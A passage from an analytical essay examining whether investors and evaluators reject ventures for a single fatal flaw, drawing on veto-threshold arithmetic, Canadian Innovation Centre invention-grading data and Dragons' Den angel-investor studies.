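Only the first row gives a strict veto threshold, a level below which no strength elsewhere can help. The other rows show the results of trade-offs. If success pays tenfold, X, which has a 10 percent chance that its legal position holds up, returns 0.73 times the stake on average, so it is a bad investment even though it just meets the veto threshold. If success pays a hundredfold, X returns 7.3 times the stake on average. Y returns 1.3 times the stake at the tenfold payoff and 13 times at the hundredfold payoff.

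A larger possible payoff therefore justifies fewer vetoes. At the other extreme, a lender who charges 8 percent for a one-year loan and recovers nothing on default has a V of only 1.08 times the stake. Any single risk that cuts the chance of repayment below about 93 percent rules out the loan.

The rule depends on a realistic V, though, because an investor who enters 100 for every venture will remove almost every veto. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 885 venture capitalists, who reported that 9 percent of their exits returned more than 10 times the investment and another 12 percent returned between 5 and 10 times. V is the best plausible result for the particular venture, so it can be well above what most exits return, but a company that sells to a small market may never return a hundredfold. A small market lowers V and so raises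 the minimum chance of success that every other part must reach.

The argument still holds under two refinements that change the thresholds. An investor who needs to triple the stake on average, to compensate for years of waiting, would replace I with 3I, which raises the thresholds to 30 and 3 percent. If a failed venture still returns an amount L, the threshold falls to (I − L) / (V − L). With a tenfold payoff and half the stake recovered on failure, it is 5.3 percent instead of 10.

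### Moderate weaknesses can still be offset

Multiplication sounds much less forgiving than addition, but logarithms turn one into the other:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The right-hand side is a score that sums its terms with equal weights, so strengths can offset weaknesses. With 90 percent on its other three parts, X needs only an 18 percent chance on its legal position to match Y. If that chance were 50 percent, X's overall chance of success would be 36 percent, nearly three times Y's. Under a multiplicative model, a weakness of that size is no reason to reject a venture.

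A venture's risks can be counted by how many times they halve its chance of success. A part with a 50 percent chance of working halves it once, a part with a 25 percent chance halves it twice, and a part with a 12.5 percent chance halves it three times. With a tenfold payoff, the chance of success can halve 3.3 times before the expected payoff drops below the stake. With a hundredfold payoff, it can halve 6.6 times. X has 3.8 halvings, 3.3 of them from its legal position. Y has 2.9, spread evenly across its parts.

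A part with a near-zero chance of success can veto a venture because improving the other parts can make up for only so much. A part with a 1 percent chance cuts the venture's overall chance to a hundredth of what it would be if that part were certain, and a part with a 0.1 percent chance cuts it to a thousandth. Raising three other parts from 60 percent to certainty multiplies the overall chance by only about 4.6, and those parts can't improve any further. The payoff has no such limit, and raising it from 10 to 100 times the stake exactly offsets a part with a 10 percent chance.

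An investor who looks only for a fatal flaw may fail to reject a venture that is slightly too weak in every part. By the same arithmetic, eight parts with a 70 percent chance each amount to 4.1 halvings, which leaves a 5.8 percent chance of success, lower than X's. Every part is far above the 10 percent threshold for a tenfold payoff, so a veto at that level would not reject the venture, even though it returns only 58 percent of the stake on average.

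### Repairs, prices and conditions

The relevant pᵢ is the chance that a part will work when the venture needs it, which may be much higher than the chance that it works today. A company with no one to run sales can hire someone. Let k be the cost of attempting a repair, r the chance that the attempt succeeds, and R the expected payoff to the investor once the part is in order. If the investor can wait for the result before putting in the main stake I, the attempt is worthwhile when

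r × (R − I) > k

Suppose the stake in X is $1 million, success pays $10 million, and a repair would raise the legal position from 10 to 90 percent. R is then $6.56 million. If the repair costs $500,000 and the investor can wait for its result before committing the stake, it is worth attempting with a 9 percent chance of success. If the investor must commit the whole $1.5 million at the start, the required chance rises to 13 percent. Both figures are low because the rest of the venture is strong. With 60 percent on each of the other three parts, R would be only $1.94 million, and even an investor who could wait would need a 53 percent chance. A single flaw in an otherwise strong venture is therefore the kind most worth repairing, and an automatic veto would rule out the attempt.

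Fixing a flaw can create new risks. Kremer describes how McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. That solved the supply problem, but a company that takes on more stages of production has more places where something can fail.

Investors often help with the repair. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 58 percent of venture capitalists said they help companies hire board members, 46 percent said they help hire employees, and 69 percent said they help find customers. Some evidence also suggests that management is easier to replace than the business itself. According to VentureBeat's *Jockeys trump horses in race to secure VC funding*, Steven Kaplan and colleagues studied the share prospectuses of successful venture-backed companies and found that the business tended to change less than the management. The study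 covered only successful companies, so it doesn't measure how many others tried to replace their managers and still failed.

Even when nobody can repair a flaw, an investor may be able to find out cheaply whether it is fatal. Kremer's sequential version of the model rests on this idea, which he illustrates with Rembrandt's workshop. Assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. An investor in X might likewise spend $100,000 to settle the legal question, then invest the remaining $900,000 only if the answer is favourable. The expected outlay falls from $1 million to $190,000, while the expected payoff stays at $729,000. Splitting the payment therefore turns a venture that would lose money on average into a good investment, provided the founders agree to the delay and the price doesn't rise after a favourable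 answer.

A lower price can compensate for part of a flaw. Suppose a company would be worth $50 million if it succeeded, and an investor puts in $1 million. With a 20 percent chance of success, the investor needs a tenth of the shares to break even. At 10 percent the investor needs a fifth, and at 4 percent, half. Below 2 percent, even owning the whole company would not be enough. This is the I/V threshold with V at its maximum, because the investor owns everything. In practice the minimum chance of success is higher than 2 percent, since founders who keep only a small share of the company have little reason to work on it.

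Other deal terms address particular flaws. If a key founder might leave, vesting makes the founder forfeit some shares on departure. If the worry is poor judgment at the top, board seats let the investor intervene. A liquidation preference puts the investor ahead of ordinary shareholders in a sale or liquidation, which raises L and so lowers the veto threshold. Gompers and colleagues found that investors usually get back up to their original stake first, and that 19 percent of deals promise at least twice that amount. Such a promise is worth little if the flaw would leave nothing to sell. Investors also said that valuation, board control, vesting and liquidation preferences are among the terms they are least flexible on, so they may already demand this protection from every venture.

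### Do ventures fail from one cause or several?

Studies of failed start-ups usually find several causes. *Startups' Roads to Failure* (Cantamessa, Gatteschi and colleagues, 2018) assigned published post-mortems of 214 start-ups to one or more categories of failure, using a scheme adapted from aviation accident investigation. A missing or wrong business model appeared in 35 percent of cases, a lack of business development in 28 percent, running out of cash in 21 percent and a product that did not fit its market in 18 percent. *Why do startups fail?* (Szathmári, Varga and colleagues, 2024) coded 50 accounts by chief executives for missing skills and found an average of 3.3 per account, and never fewer than two. The most common were a failure to seek information, in 35 accounts, and too little attention to customers, in 33.

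These counts depend heavily on the method. Szathmári and colleagues chose only detailed accounts and searched them for 20 possible competencies, so they were likely to find several in each story. Before discussion, pairs of their three coders agreed on an average of only 57.8 percent of judgments. Causes can also be stages of one process. Cantamessa and colleagues say that running out of cash normally results from other problems, such as bad management or a poor understanding of the market. If a post-mortem lists a wrong business model, too few customers, no new investors and an empty bank account, all four may stem from one flaw.

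A failed venture can have several separate flaws, each of which would have sunk it alone. If ventures have eight independent parts, each with an 80 percent chance of working, and any one failure is fatal, about 17 percent of the ventures succeed. Of those that fail, 40 percent have one broken part and 60 percent have two or more, so most post-mortems would correctly list several causes. Multiple causes weaken the case for repair, because fixing one fatal flaw doesn't save a venture that has another.

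Investors give a simpler account than the post-mortems. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 92 percent of venture capital firms called the team an important factor in their failed investments, and 55 percent called it the most important. Another 31 percent put business model, technology, market or industry first, and 12 percent put timing or luck first. But firms could name only one most important factor, even when a failure had several causes. Very few investors put their own contribution first for either success or failure, which Gompers and colleagues take as a sign of honesty. That is persuasive for the successes, but investors who prefer to blame someone else would give the same answer about their failures.

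Explanations of failure clearly depend on who gives them. Zacharakis and colleagues (1999), in *Differing perceptions of new venture failure*, asked entrepreneurs and venture capitalists about the same failures. The entrepreneurs acknowledged causes inside the company, while the investors pointed to causes outside it. Both groups were more likely to blame internal causes when discussing other people's ventures. The investors' answers conflict with the later survey, in which the team came first by a wide margin, so even the direction of investors' bias is uncertain.

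People who give up on a venture may also remember its prospects as worse than they had judged them at the time. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, used a panel that had asked 198 people, while they were trying to start a business, how likely they were to get it running. After they had given up, interviewers asked them to recall how likely success had seemed at the beginning, and their answers were on average 18.5 percentage points lower than their original estimates. Cassar and Craig argue that people who misremember their odds in this way can overlook other explanations for the failure. They measured memories of probabilities, not of causes, but a founder who now believes the venture always looked doubtful may also find it easy to name the flaw that doomed it.

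A deeper problem is that neither collection of post-mortems includes ventures that succeeded. If 35 percent of successful start-ups also had a poor business model at some point, the same rate among failed start-ups would not help explain why they failed. To learn whether a flaw is fatal, researchers need judgments of both successful and failed ventures recorded before the outcome was known, such as the ones that evaluators at the Canadian Innovation Centre made.

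## Did critical flaws predict which inventions reached the market?

The Canadian Innovation Centre, a not-for-profit agency in Waterloo, Ontario, started its Inventor's Assistance Program in 1976. By 2000, its analysts had evaluated more than 13,000 inventions. Researchers later telephoned samples of the inventors to ask whether their inventions had ever sold.

### How the analysts graded an invention

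*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes the procedure. Inventors paid a fee, about US$185 in 1995, and sent in a questionnaire with any sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, usually an engineer, searched databases and compared the invention with similar ones in the Centre's library of past reviews, but avoided personal contact with the inventor. The work took five to seven hours, sometimes spread over several weeks.

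The analyst marked the invention as very good (A), moderate (B) or critically flawed (C) on each of 37 criteria, including technical feasibility, legality, patent protection, tooling cost, appearance and ease of learning. The analyst then proposed an overall grade from A to E, using judgment rather than a formula, and analysts agreed on the final grade at a meeting.

The senior analyst told the researchers that this judgment combined two rules. An invention with a critical flaw on one or more criteria received a D or an E. If there were no critical flaws, or few, the analysts usually added up the marks in some way. This description is not quite consistent, because the first rule lets any of the 37 criteria veto an invention, while "or few" implies that some inventions with a critical flaw were not vetoed.

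A D rating typically meant that the invention had little or no novelty. The Centre gave an E only for obvious technical flaws that its analysts believed nobody could correct, so an E was closer than a D to a judgment that the invention had a fatal flaw.

The form treats all 37 criteria alike, although some are far more essential than others. A product must comply with safety law to be sold lawfully, but many products are profitable without ever leading to a product line, another of the criteria. The scale also leaves little room for exceptional strengths. *Predictors of the Survival of Innovations* (Åstebro and Michela, 2005) gives the three marks as "acceptable", "borderline" and "critical weakness". If the top mark means only "acceptable", an outstanding advantage counts the same as an adequate one, and the data can't show whether outstanding advantages made up for flaws.

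The marks were probably fairly consistent. New analysts had two days of training and two weeks of close supervision, and the same senior analyst worked there from 1981 to 2000. An earlier test of the form, with 86 judges and six products, found high reliability.

### What happened to the inventions

Åstebro and Koehler had data on 559 inventions from the first survey, which the Centre had evaluated between July 1989 and 1993. Of these, 60 had reached the market. The second survey added 465 inventions evaluated from 1994 to 2001, of which 40 had reached the market. An invention counted as a success if it or a later version had ever earned sales revenue.

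| Overall grade and advice | Inventions, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Inventions, 1994–2001 | Reached the market | Median return if sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% | +26% (A and B together) |
| B: may go forward, but needs more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% | |
| C: may go forward, returns likely modest | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% | −13.2% |
| D: doubtful, development not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% | −28.5% |
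| E: strongly advised to stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% | |

In the first period, about 30 percent of inventions graded A, B or C reached the market, compared with 3.6 percent of those graded D or E. Returns were also higher for better grades, although more than half of the C-rated inventions that sold lost money. Median returns don't reflect the rare, very profitable inventions that matter most to an investor.

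Only one of the 70 inventions with an E reached the market, compared with 14 of the 341 with a D. This is weak support for treating an uncorrectable technical flaw as worse than a lack of novelty, because the numbers are so small. Even if inventions with an E had the same chance as those with a D, a group of 70 would produce one success or none about one time in five.

The grades predicted success much less well in the second period. The percentages in the table imply that 6 of the 40 successes had a B, 8 had a C and 26 had a D. An investor who turned down every invention with a D or E would have missed 65 percent of the successes, up from 25 percent in the first period.

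The decline also appears when a randomly chosen invention that sold is compared with a randomly chosen one that did not. Counting ties as half, the one that sold had the better grade 81 percent of the time in the first period and 60 percent in the second, where chance would give 50 percent. By the second period, the analysts had largely stopped using the extreme grades and gave 82 percent of inventions a D, so most inventions could no longer be told apart by grade.

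The projects were also small: inventors had spent an average of 6,625 Canadian dollars on development before the evaluation. Åstebro and Michela report that 47 percent of the inventions were consumer products and only 6 percent were high technology. The results may not carry over to companies that seek venture capital.

### Accuracy against a rule that rejects everything

To measure the experts' accuracy, Åstebro and Koehler treated a grade of A, B or C as a forecast of success and a D or E as a forecast of failure. They compared the experts with two statistical models, both based on the experts' marks. The first, which psychologists call a "bootstrap" model, predicts the experts' own decisions, and the second predicts the outcomes.

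| | 1989–93 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the experts | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy of the linear model of the experts | 78.2% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy of the model fitted to outcomes | 80.5% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy of always predicting failure | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Successes the experts accepted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Failures the experts rejected | 396 of 499 (79%) | 363 of 425 (85%) |
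| Share of accepted inventions that succeeded | 30% | 18% |

Always predicting failure beats everyone on accuracy, as it did with the 1,000 imaginary ventures, but Åstebro and Koehler point out that it would be useless to a program meant to identify promising inventions. In the first period, choosing 60 inventions at random would have been 80.7 percent accurate, compared with 78.9 percent for the experts, but it would have found about 7 of the successes, while the experts found 45.

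Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the experts continued to forecast accurately after 1993. The experts' accuracy rose, but mainly because they rejected 84 percent of inventions instead of 74 percent, at a time when slightly fewer succeeded. They still did better than chance, since 14 of the 76 inventions they accepted in the second period succeeded, while a random selection of 76 would have included six or seven successes.

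It's also unclear whether the experts outperformed the models in the second period. The researchers set the models' cutoffs so that each would identify about three quarters of the successes in the first period, but they report only overall accuracy for the second. A model with 72.0 percent accuracy could have identified 30 of the 40 successes, more than twice as many as the experts did, while accepting more failures than they did.

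A fairer comparison uses only the inventions from 1993, with models fitted to the previous four years. The experts correctly predicted the outcomes of 83.8 percent of these inventions, and a model with four criteria correctly predicted 82.6 percent. A model with all 34 usable criteria was right for 71.9 percent, because it had fitted chance patterns in the earlier data. Seventeen of the 167 inventions succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 89.8 percent of the time.

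### From grades to probabilities

An investor needs a probability of success as well as a ranking, because the price depends on that probability. Åstebro and Koehler argue that the experts' forecasts were too optimistic and too extreme because the experts concentrated on the individual invention and paid too little attention to how few inventions succeed and how hard success is to predict. Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez (2024), in *Entrepreneurs*, repeat this conclusion in a review of theories of entrepreneurial judgment and add that the experts were good at separating the extreme cases.

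The evidence on ranking is solid for the first period, but the evidence that the analysts were too optimistic is weaker. The analysts never stated probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler used their linear model of the analysts' judgments, which estimates the probability that an invention will get an A, B or C. That probability averages 26 percent because 26 percent of the inventions received those grades, and it is bound to look too optimistic when only 11 percent succeed. But a C came with a warning of modest returns, and an analyst who gave one may not have expected the invention to sell. Before seeing any data on outcomes, the senior analyst had said that the program expected fewer than 10 percent of inventions to succeed, which was close to the actual 11 percent.

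The proposed remedy is sensible either way. An organisation can use the success rate of past projects with a given grade as its forecast. It would have to keep the rates up to date, since the success rate for D grades rose from 4 to 7 percent between the two periods and A grades almost disappeared.

### Did the analysts really use a veto?

The linear model of the experts is a logistic regression with ten criteria, including profitability, functional performance, patent protection and tooling cost. It has no veto, yet it reproduced 503 of the experts' 559 decisions, or 90 percent. Guessing "D or E" every time would have matched 74 percent of the decisions.

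If the analysts had often vetoed inventions with a profile like venture X's, the model should have accepted many inventions that the analysts rejected. This happened only 30 times. The published totals imply the following split.

| | Linear model accepts | Linear model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 122 inventions, 42 sold (34%) | 26 inventions, 3 sold (12%) |
| Experts reject | 30 inventions, 3 sold (10%) | 381 inventions, 12 sold (3%) |

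The experts and the model disagreed in 56 cases, of which the experts were right in 30 and the model in 26. About one in ten of these inventions succeeded, whether the experts or the model had been more favourable, which is close to the rate for all inventions. Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the experts' departures from the model were random.

But the experts may have been right to doubt some of the inventions that the model accepted. Of those inventions, 10 percent of the ones the experts rejected sold, compared with 34 percent of the rest. The experts rejected 30, and three sold. If they had picked the 30 at random, about nine should have sold. The experts may have noticed something that the model missed, possibly a fatal flaw. Or the 30 may have been borderline cases that the model only just accepted, and would have done worse than the others anyway. The table's totals don't show which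 explanation is right.

The 90 percent agreement is therefore weak evidence against the veto that the senior analyst described, partly because the marks tended to go together. An invention with a critical flaw on one criterion was likely to have poor marks on related ones, so a veto and a sum would both reject it. Logistic regression also adds effects on the log odds, which means each worse mark multiplies the odds of acceptance by a fixed factor. The model's success is evidence against a sharp cutoff, but not against experts having thought of the parts of a business as multiplying together.

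The model also predicted new decisions poorly. It matched 80.9 percent of the experts' decisions from 1994 to 2001, but guessing "D or E" every time would have matched 83.7 percent. Åstebro and Koehler attribute this partly to a change in how the analysts graded. A direct test of the veto would count how many inventions with exactly one critical flaw still received an A, B or C. The researchers had the marks needed for this count but did not report it.

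### How much did a critical flaw hurt?

Even if the analysts did use a veto, the flaws that triggered it may not have been fatal. The best evidence comes from a comparison that Åstebro and Koehler made for another purpose. They scored inventions on two criteria, demand predictability and development risk, counting a very good mark as 1, a moderate one as 0 and a critical flaw as −1, and then added the two scores. The total was −1 or lower for 201 inventions, each of which had a critical flaw on at least one criterion and no very good mark on the other.

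Roughly 4 percent of the 201 inventions with a critical flaw reached the market, compared with 15 percent of the other 358. (The paper gives the lower rate as 0.37, evidently a misprint for 0.037, since only about seven of the 60 successes were in that group.) Strengths elsewhere or a larger payoff could make up for a success rate about a quarter as high. The flaw itself may account for only part of the difference, because the inventions that had it were probably weaker in other ways too.

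A strict veto on these two criteria would have rejected all 201 inventions, more than a third of the sample, including about seven of the successes. It would also have rejected some of the other 358, because an invention with a critical flaw on one criterion can still total 0 if it has a very good mark on the other.

The model fitted to outcomes used only four criteria: profitability, development risk, functional performance and protection. Åstebro and Koehler also tested whether the effect of one criterion depended on the score on another, as it would if a bad score on one made the others irrelevant. Adding every pairwise interaction among the four to the model fitted to 1989 to 1992 data didn't improve its forecasts for 1993. This is some evidence against a fatal flaw among those four criteria. However, a logistic model already multiplies the criteria's effects on the odds of success, and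 with so few successes the test could have missed a real interaction.

The other criteria added little to the forecasts, so there is no statistical case for giving each of them a veto. Flaws on them may still have done harm. Åstebro and Michela note that severe safety problems may be too rare in data like these for their effect to show. If only two or three inventions in the sample were illegal to sell, a regression would probably drop legality, even if all of them failed for that reason.

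### Counting strengths and flaws separately

Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, tried to describe the experts' judgments with a simpler rule that counts good and bad marks separately. Jetter and Albar (2013), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics for New Product Screening*, say that this rule ignores some criteria and weights the rest equally, and that it outperformed a statistical rule with optimal weights.

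Åstebro and Elhedhli call the model "conjunctive", but it does not require a minimum on every criterion. It joins two conditions on the counts. If G is the number of good marks and F the number of critical flaws, a rule of this type accepts an invention when

G ≥ g and F ≤ f

for some cutoffs g and f. A one-flaw veto is the special case in which f is zero. The table compares three rules on invented examples, using 37 criteria and illustrative cutoffs of at least 10 good marks and at most 3 flaws. The middle rule subtracts the flaws from the good marks and requires a balance of at least 10.

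| Good, moderate and flawed marks | One-flaw veto | Good marks minus flaws | Two separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 16, 1 | reject | 19, accept | accept |
| 25, 4, 8 | reject | 17, accept | reject |
| 5, 32, 0 | pass | 5, reject | reject |

The first invention passes despite its one flaw, whereas a one-flaw veto would reject it. The second has more good marks than the first, but no number of good marks can make up for eight flaws, so the rule is still non-compensatory. As in tallying, only the number of flaws matters, not which ones they are, so under these cutoffs an invention can pass with a single critical flaw in legality but not with four minor flaws. This rule fits the senior analyst's phrase "no (or few)" better than a strict veto does.

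The model matched 91.8 percent of the experts' correct forecasts. This figure is not comparable with the linear model's 90 percent, which covers all 559 decisions, including the experts' mistakes. The cases that experts get right are probably clearer, so they should be easier to reproduce with a simple rule.

Åstebro and Elhedhli also report that the model correctly predicted 86.0 percent of outcomes for inventions from a later period than the ones used to build it. That is higher than the 81.1 percent for the experts or either of the regressions in the 2007 paper's later sample, but the comparison means little unless the rules were tested on the same inventions and we know how many successes each one identified. On the 465 inventions from 1994 to 2001, for example, 86.0 percent accuracy would mean 400 correct forecasts, fewer than the 425 from always predicting failure. A rule could get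 400 right by identifying all 40 successes and 360 of the failures, or by identifying none of the successes and 400 of the failures.

The result supports the claim that a simple count can match complicated weights on this kind of data. It is not evidence that one flaw should rule out a venture, because the rule that did well is based on the number of flaws and also on strengths.

### Where the 80.9 percent figure comes from

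The accuracy of 80.9 percent on 561 projects sometimes cited in accounts of the Centre's method comes from *Key Success Factors for Technological Entrepreneurs' R&D Projects* (Åstebro, 2004). The paper examined 36 characteristics and found four that best predicted whether a project would reach the market: expected profitability, technological opportunity, development risk and appropriability, meaning how well the inventor can stop imitators from taking the profits. The accuracy figure is for predictions using these four characteristics on projects not used to fit the model.

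The 80.9 percent figure almost certainly comes from a regression. Three of the four characteristics clearly correspond to criteria that the 2007 logistic regression selected (appropriability is close to protection), and the fourth, technological opportunity, probably overlaps with functional performance. A regression is compensatory, so the figure is not evidence for a veto. By coincidence, the same number appears in the 2007 paper as the rate at which the linear model matched the experts' later decisions, but that rate does not measure whether inventions succeeded.

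Åstebro also writes that the four-characteristic model did better than the forecasts of R&D managers and venture capitalists. Zacharakis and Meyer (2000), whose results Åstebro and Koehler summarise, found average accuracies between 17.1 and 39.5 percent for 51 experienced venture capitalists. But those investors judged different ventures, and accuracy depends heavily on the share of candidates that succeed. Åstebro and Michela count 50 successes among 561 inventions from the same program and years, a slightly lower number than in the 2007 paper. At that success rate, always predicting failure would be right 91 percent of the time.

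### Could the advice have caused the failures?

The Centre told inventors their grades and advised those with a D or E to stop. An inventor who followed that advice never sold the invention, so the survey recorded a failure and the forecast looked correct. Even if the marks were worthless, the grades could still predict outcomes because inventors followed the advice.

This would make the rate of false rejections look too low. In the first period, 15 inventions with a D or E reached the market. If the advice stopped one in four of those that would otherwise have reached it, there would have been 20 without the advice, and the experts would have identified 45 of 65 potential successes, or 69 percent instead of 75. If it stopped half of them, the share would be 60 percent. Good grades could add to the problem by encouraging inventors to launch products they would otherwise have dropped.

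In response, Åstebro and Koehler cite a 2004 working paper in which Åstebro and Chen estimated how much the advice changed an inventor's chance of reaching the market, after allowing for the invention's quality. They found that quality explained most of what inventors did, and that the advice probably shifted their expectations only slightly. Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the bias is too small to overturn their results for most inventions. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how well a statistical index can measure quality, because the Centre did not withhold its advice from a random comparison group.

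The returns offer some independent support. Inventors who went to market despite a D had a median return of −28.5 percent. Advice to stop could hardly have caused that loss directly, although a discouraged inventor might have put less into marketing. Third parties also showed no particular preference for inventions because of their grade. The problem does not affect the comparison between the experts and the linear model of their decisions, because the analysts settled both the marks and the grades before the inventors received any advice.

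An investor's refusal can harm a venture more than a bad grade can, because it denies the venture money it needs. Studies of angel investors therefore have to separate the reasons for a refusal from its effects. Some of these studies use a later eight-factor version of the Centre's form.

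## Do angel investors reject a venture for one flaw?

Business angels, wealthy people who invest their own money in young companies, turn down more than 95 percent of the entrepreneurs who approach them. Their meetings with entrepreneurs are usually private, and investors may later misremember how they decided. Maxwell, Jeffrey and Lévesque (2011), in *Business angel early stage decision making*, avoided both problems by using recordings of *Dragons' Den*, a Canadian television programme on which entrepreneurs ask five investors for money. They conclude that the investors begin with elimination by aspects, rejecting any venture with even one fatal flaw and moving all the others to the next stage.

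The recordings show that the Dragons could name a flaw in the ventures they refused, but it is much less clear whether they would have rejected an otherwise excellent venture for the same flaw.

### Eight factors and 150 pitches

Andrew Maxwell had reduced the Canadian Innovation Centre's 37 criteria to eight. In a newspaper article about the study, Deutsch and Lévesque (2014) explain that the team used unedited recordings of all 150 pitches from one season. The recordings averaged 45 minutes, eight to ten times as long as the versions shown on television. Three trained raters coded each pitch independently and agreed 95 percent of the time.

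Grades ran from A+ to C−, and a C usually meant a fatal flaw. The project's coding instructions define them as follows.

| Factor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market potential | over $20 million | over $5 million | hard to predict, probably under $5 million |
| Adoption | customers will adopt it easily | benefits harder to identify | no clear benefits, or major obstacles |
| Protectability | patent or other significant barrier | not easy to copy | anyone could copy it easily |
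| Relevant experience | significant | limited, but adequate knowledge | no evidence of the required experience |
| Product status | finished | design complete | needs more research and development |
| Route to market | realistic plan or a distribution partner | options identified, no agreements | little thought given to distribution |
| Customer engagement | customers committed to buying | customers involved in development | no first customer identified |
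| Financial model | sound business model and cash management | unclear profitability | no evidence of profit or cash management |

Many of these flaws are much milder than one that leaves a venture almost no chance of success. The definitions of a C for market, experience, route to market, customers and finance all include something the entrepreneur has not yet shown, found or thought through. A company with no first customer, for example, can still look for one.

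*How Can You Attract Angel Investors to Your Business?*, a 2012 York University summary, reports that 16 of the 150 ventures received an offer and that none of the 16 had a fatal flaw. Deutsch and Lévesque describe the 16 as finalists that the Dragons then examined more closely, so fewer may have received offers.

*Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (Katcharovski and Maxwell, 2025) reports that the original eight-factor method was 87.5 percent accurate at predicting which ventures would get past the first stage, and 100 percent accurate at predicting which ones the Dragons would reject for a fatal flaw. The 87.5 percent figure can't refer to all 150 pitches, because 87.5 percent of 150 isn't a whole number. It also doesn't fit the 2011 result, in which a rule that passed every venture without a flaw and stopped the rest would have been right every time. The figure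 probably comes from a smaller or separate test. For comparison, predicting rejection for all 150 ventures would have been right 134 times, or 89.3 percent.

### Did the raters know what the investors thought?

The raters almost certainly knew the Dragons' objections when they graded the ventures. The recordings showed every exchange between the Dragons and the entrepreneurs, including the Dragons' explanations of their refusals. The coding instructions put the eight grades and the reason for rejection on the same sheet. A rater who had just heard a Dragon complain that anyone could copy the product would be unlikely to give it an A for protectability. In *Trustworthiness*, a later paper on the same programme, Maxwell and Lévesque (2014) refer to a fatal flaw "as perceived by the BA" (business angel).

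This makes the result partly circular. Suppose a Dragon scores ventures out of ten on market, product, team and legal position, and invests if the average is at least 6. A venture with scores of 6, 5, 5 and 4 averages 5, so the Dragon declines. The programme calls for a reason, so the Dragon picks the lowest score and says the product has no legal protection, and the rater enters a C. When a Dragon makes an offer, the rater hears no such complaint and enters no C. By the end of the season, every rejected venture has a fatal flaw on its record and no accepted venture does, even though the Dragon decided by averaging scores.

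Either rule could therefore produce a perfect match between flaws and rejections. The raters' 95 percent agreement doesn't help to decide between the two rules, since all three raters heard the same explanations.

The timing of the refusals could be better evidence of a veto. Maxwell and Lévesque report that the Dragons eliminated most ventures quickly, and a Dragon who drops out before the entrepreneur has mentioned distribution can't have scored it. An investor who adds up scores may also stop early, but only when the remaining criteria can no longer lift the average to the pass mark. If the pass mark is an average of 6 out of 10 on four criteria, a venture that scores 1 on the first can still average 7.75. This investor would therefore keep listening, so a refusal at that point would be evidence of a veto. Researchers could look for such refusals by noting which factors had come up before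 each Dragon dropped out.

The result of a pitch also doesn't show that any single investor insisted on a minimum for all eight factors, because a pitch fails only when all five Dragons refuse. They may refuse for five different reasons, or four may object to a flaw that the fifth would accept.

### After the first cut

Maxwell and Lévesque follow 602 pitches from four seasons through the later stages.

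| Stage | Ventures |
|---|---|
| Pitched to the Dragons | 602 |
| Rejected for a fatal flaw | 436 |
| Rejected for too little return or too high a chance of failure | 112 |
| Remaining | 54 |
| Received an offer | 32 |
| Accepted the offer | 26 |

Fewer than half of the accepted offers led to a completed investment, so even a deal agreed on camera is a poor indicator of whether the venture gets the money.

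Raters found a fatal flaw in 72 percent of these ventures. The figure for the original 150 was 89 percent, assuming that only the 16 finalists had no fatal flaw. Either the entrepreneurs differed from season to season or the raters became more lenient.

In *Failing Fast*, a thesis on the 150 pitches, Maxwell concedes that the first cut may not be the most accurate method but argues that it takes investors the least effort. With fewer ventures left, they have time to weigh strengths against weaknesses. This is a sensible approach, although the first cut may already have removed a good venture.

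The later papers also find non-compensatory decisions after the first cut. In *The non-compensatory relationship between risk and return in business angel investment*, Jeffrey, Lévesque and Maxwell (2016) examined the 166 ventures without a fatal flaw. The Dragons rejected 67 of them: 22 for insufficient return, 18 for excessive risk, and 27 for both, though the two observers disagreed about two of these. Jeffrey and colleagues conclude that each Dragon has a minimum return and a maximum risk, and that no return can make up for a risk above the maximum.

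Such a rule would be costly for an equity investor, because the acceptable risk depends on the payoff. But the Dragons' explanations don't establish that they ignored the payoff. "Too risky" may be short for "too risky for what I would earn". The coding instructions' examples of insufficient return include an investor who objects that the percentage of the company on offer is too small. A larger share would have met that objection, so the price could compensate for the weakness. To test the claim, researchers would need ratings of risk and return from people who didn't know the Dragons' decisions, and enough ventures that were both very risky and potentially very profitable.

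*Business Angel Decision Making*, a later thesis by Maxwell, adds a stage at which the Dragons judge the entrepreneur's abilities, experience and character. This stage presumably accounts for the other 45 of the 112 rejections. Low levels of these qualities made rejection more likely, but so could too much of some traits. For example, an entrepreneur may need confidence but have too much of it to take advice. Neither a simple minimum nor an ordinary weighted score accounts for a trait that helps up to a point and then becomes a flaw.

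The last 54 ventures provide the clearest example of something close to a veto. Maxwell and Lévesque had two observers count behaviour that built, damaged or violated trust. A violation is deliberate, such as claiming false experience, while damage is unintentional. Only one of the 12 entrepreneurs who violated trust received an offer, compared with 31 of the other 42. Maxwell and Lévesque say the observers coded this behaviour without knowing the outcomes, but the observers also noted from the same recordings whether the Dragons made an offer.

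Entrepreneurs could recover from unintentionally damaging trust. Every offer to someone who had damaged or violated trust came with a control, such as a requirement that the investor sign all cheques. The Dragons proposed no controls to the 22 entrepreneurs they rejected, but this is weak evidence that controls cause offers, because a Dragon who isn't going to invest has no reason to propose one.

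### What one angel group wrote in its files

Written records avoid the pressure that television puts on investors to give a reason. *Angel group members' decision process and rejection criteria* (Carpentier and Suret, 2015) studied the files of a Canadian group that decided on 636 proposals and funded 15. A gatekeeper rejected or lost 448 proposals at the first step, and 313 of the emails from that step gave only one reason. After that, the files usually contained one reason per rejection.

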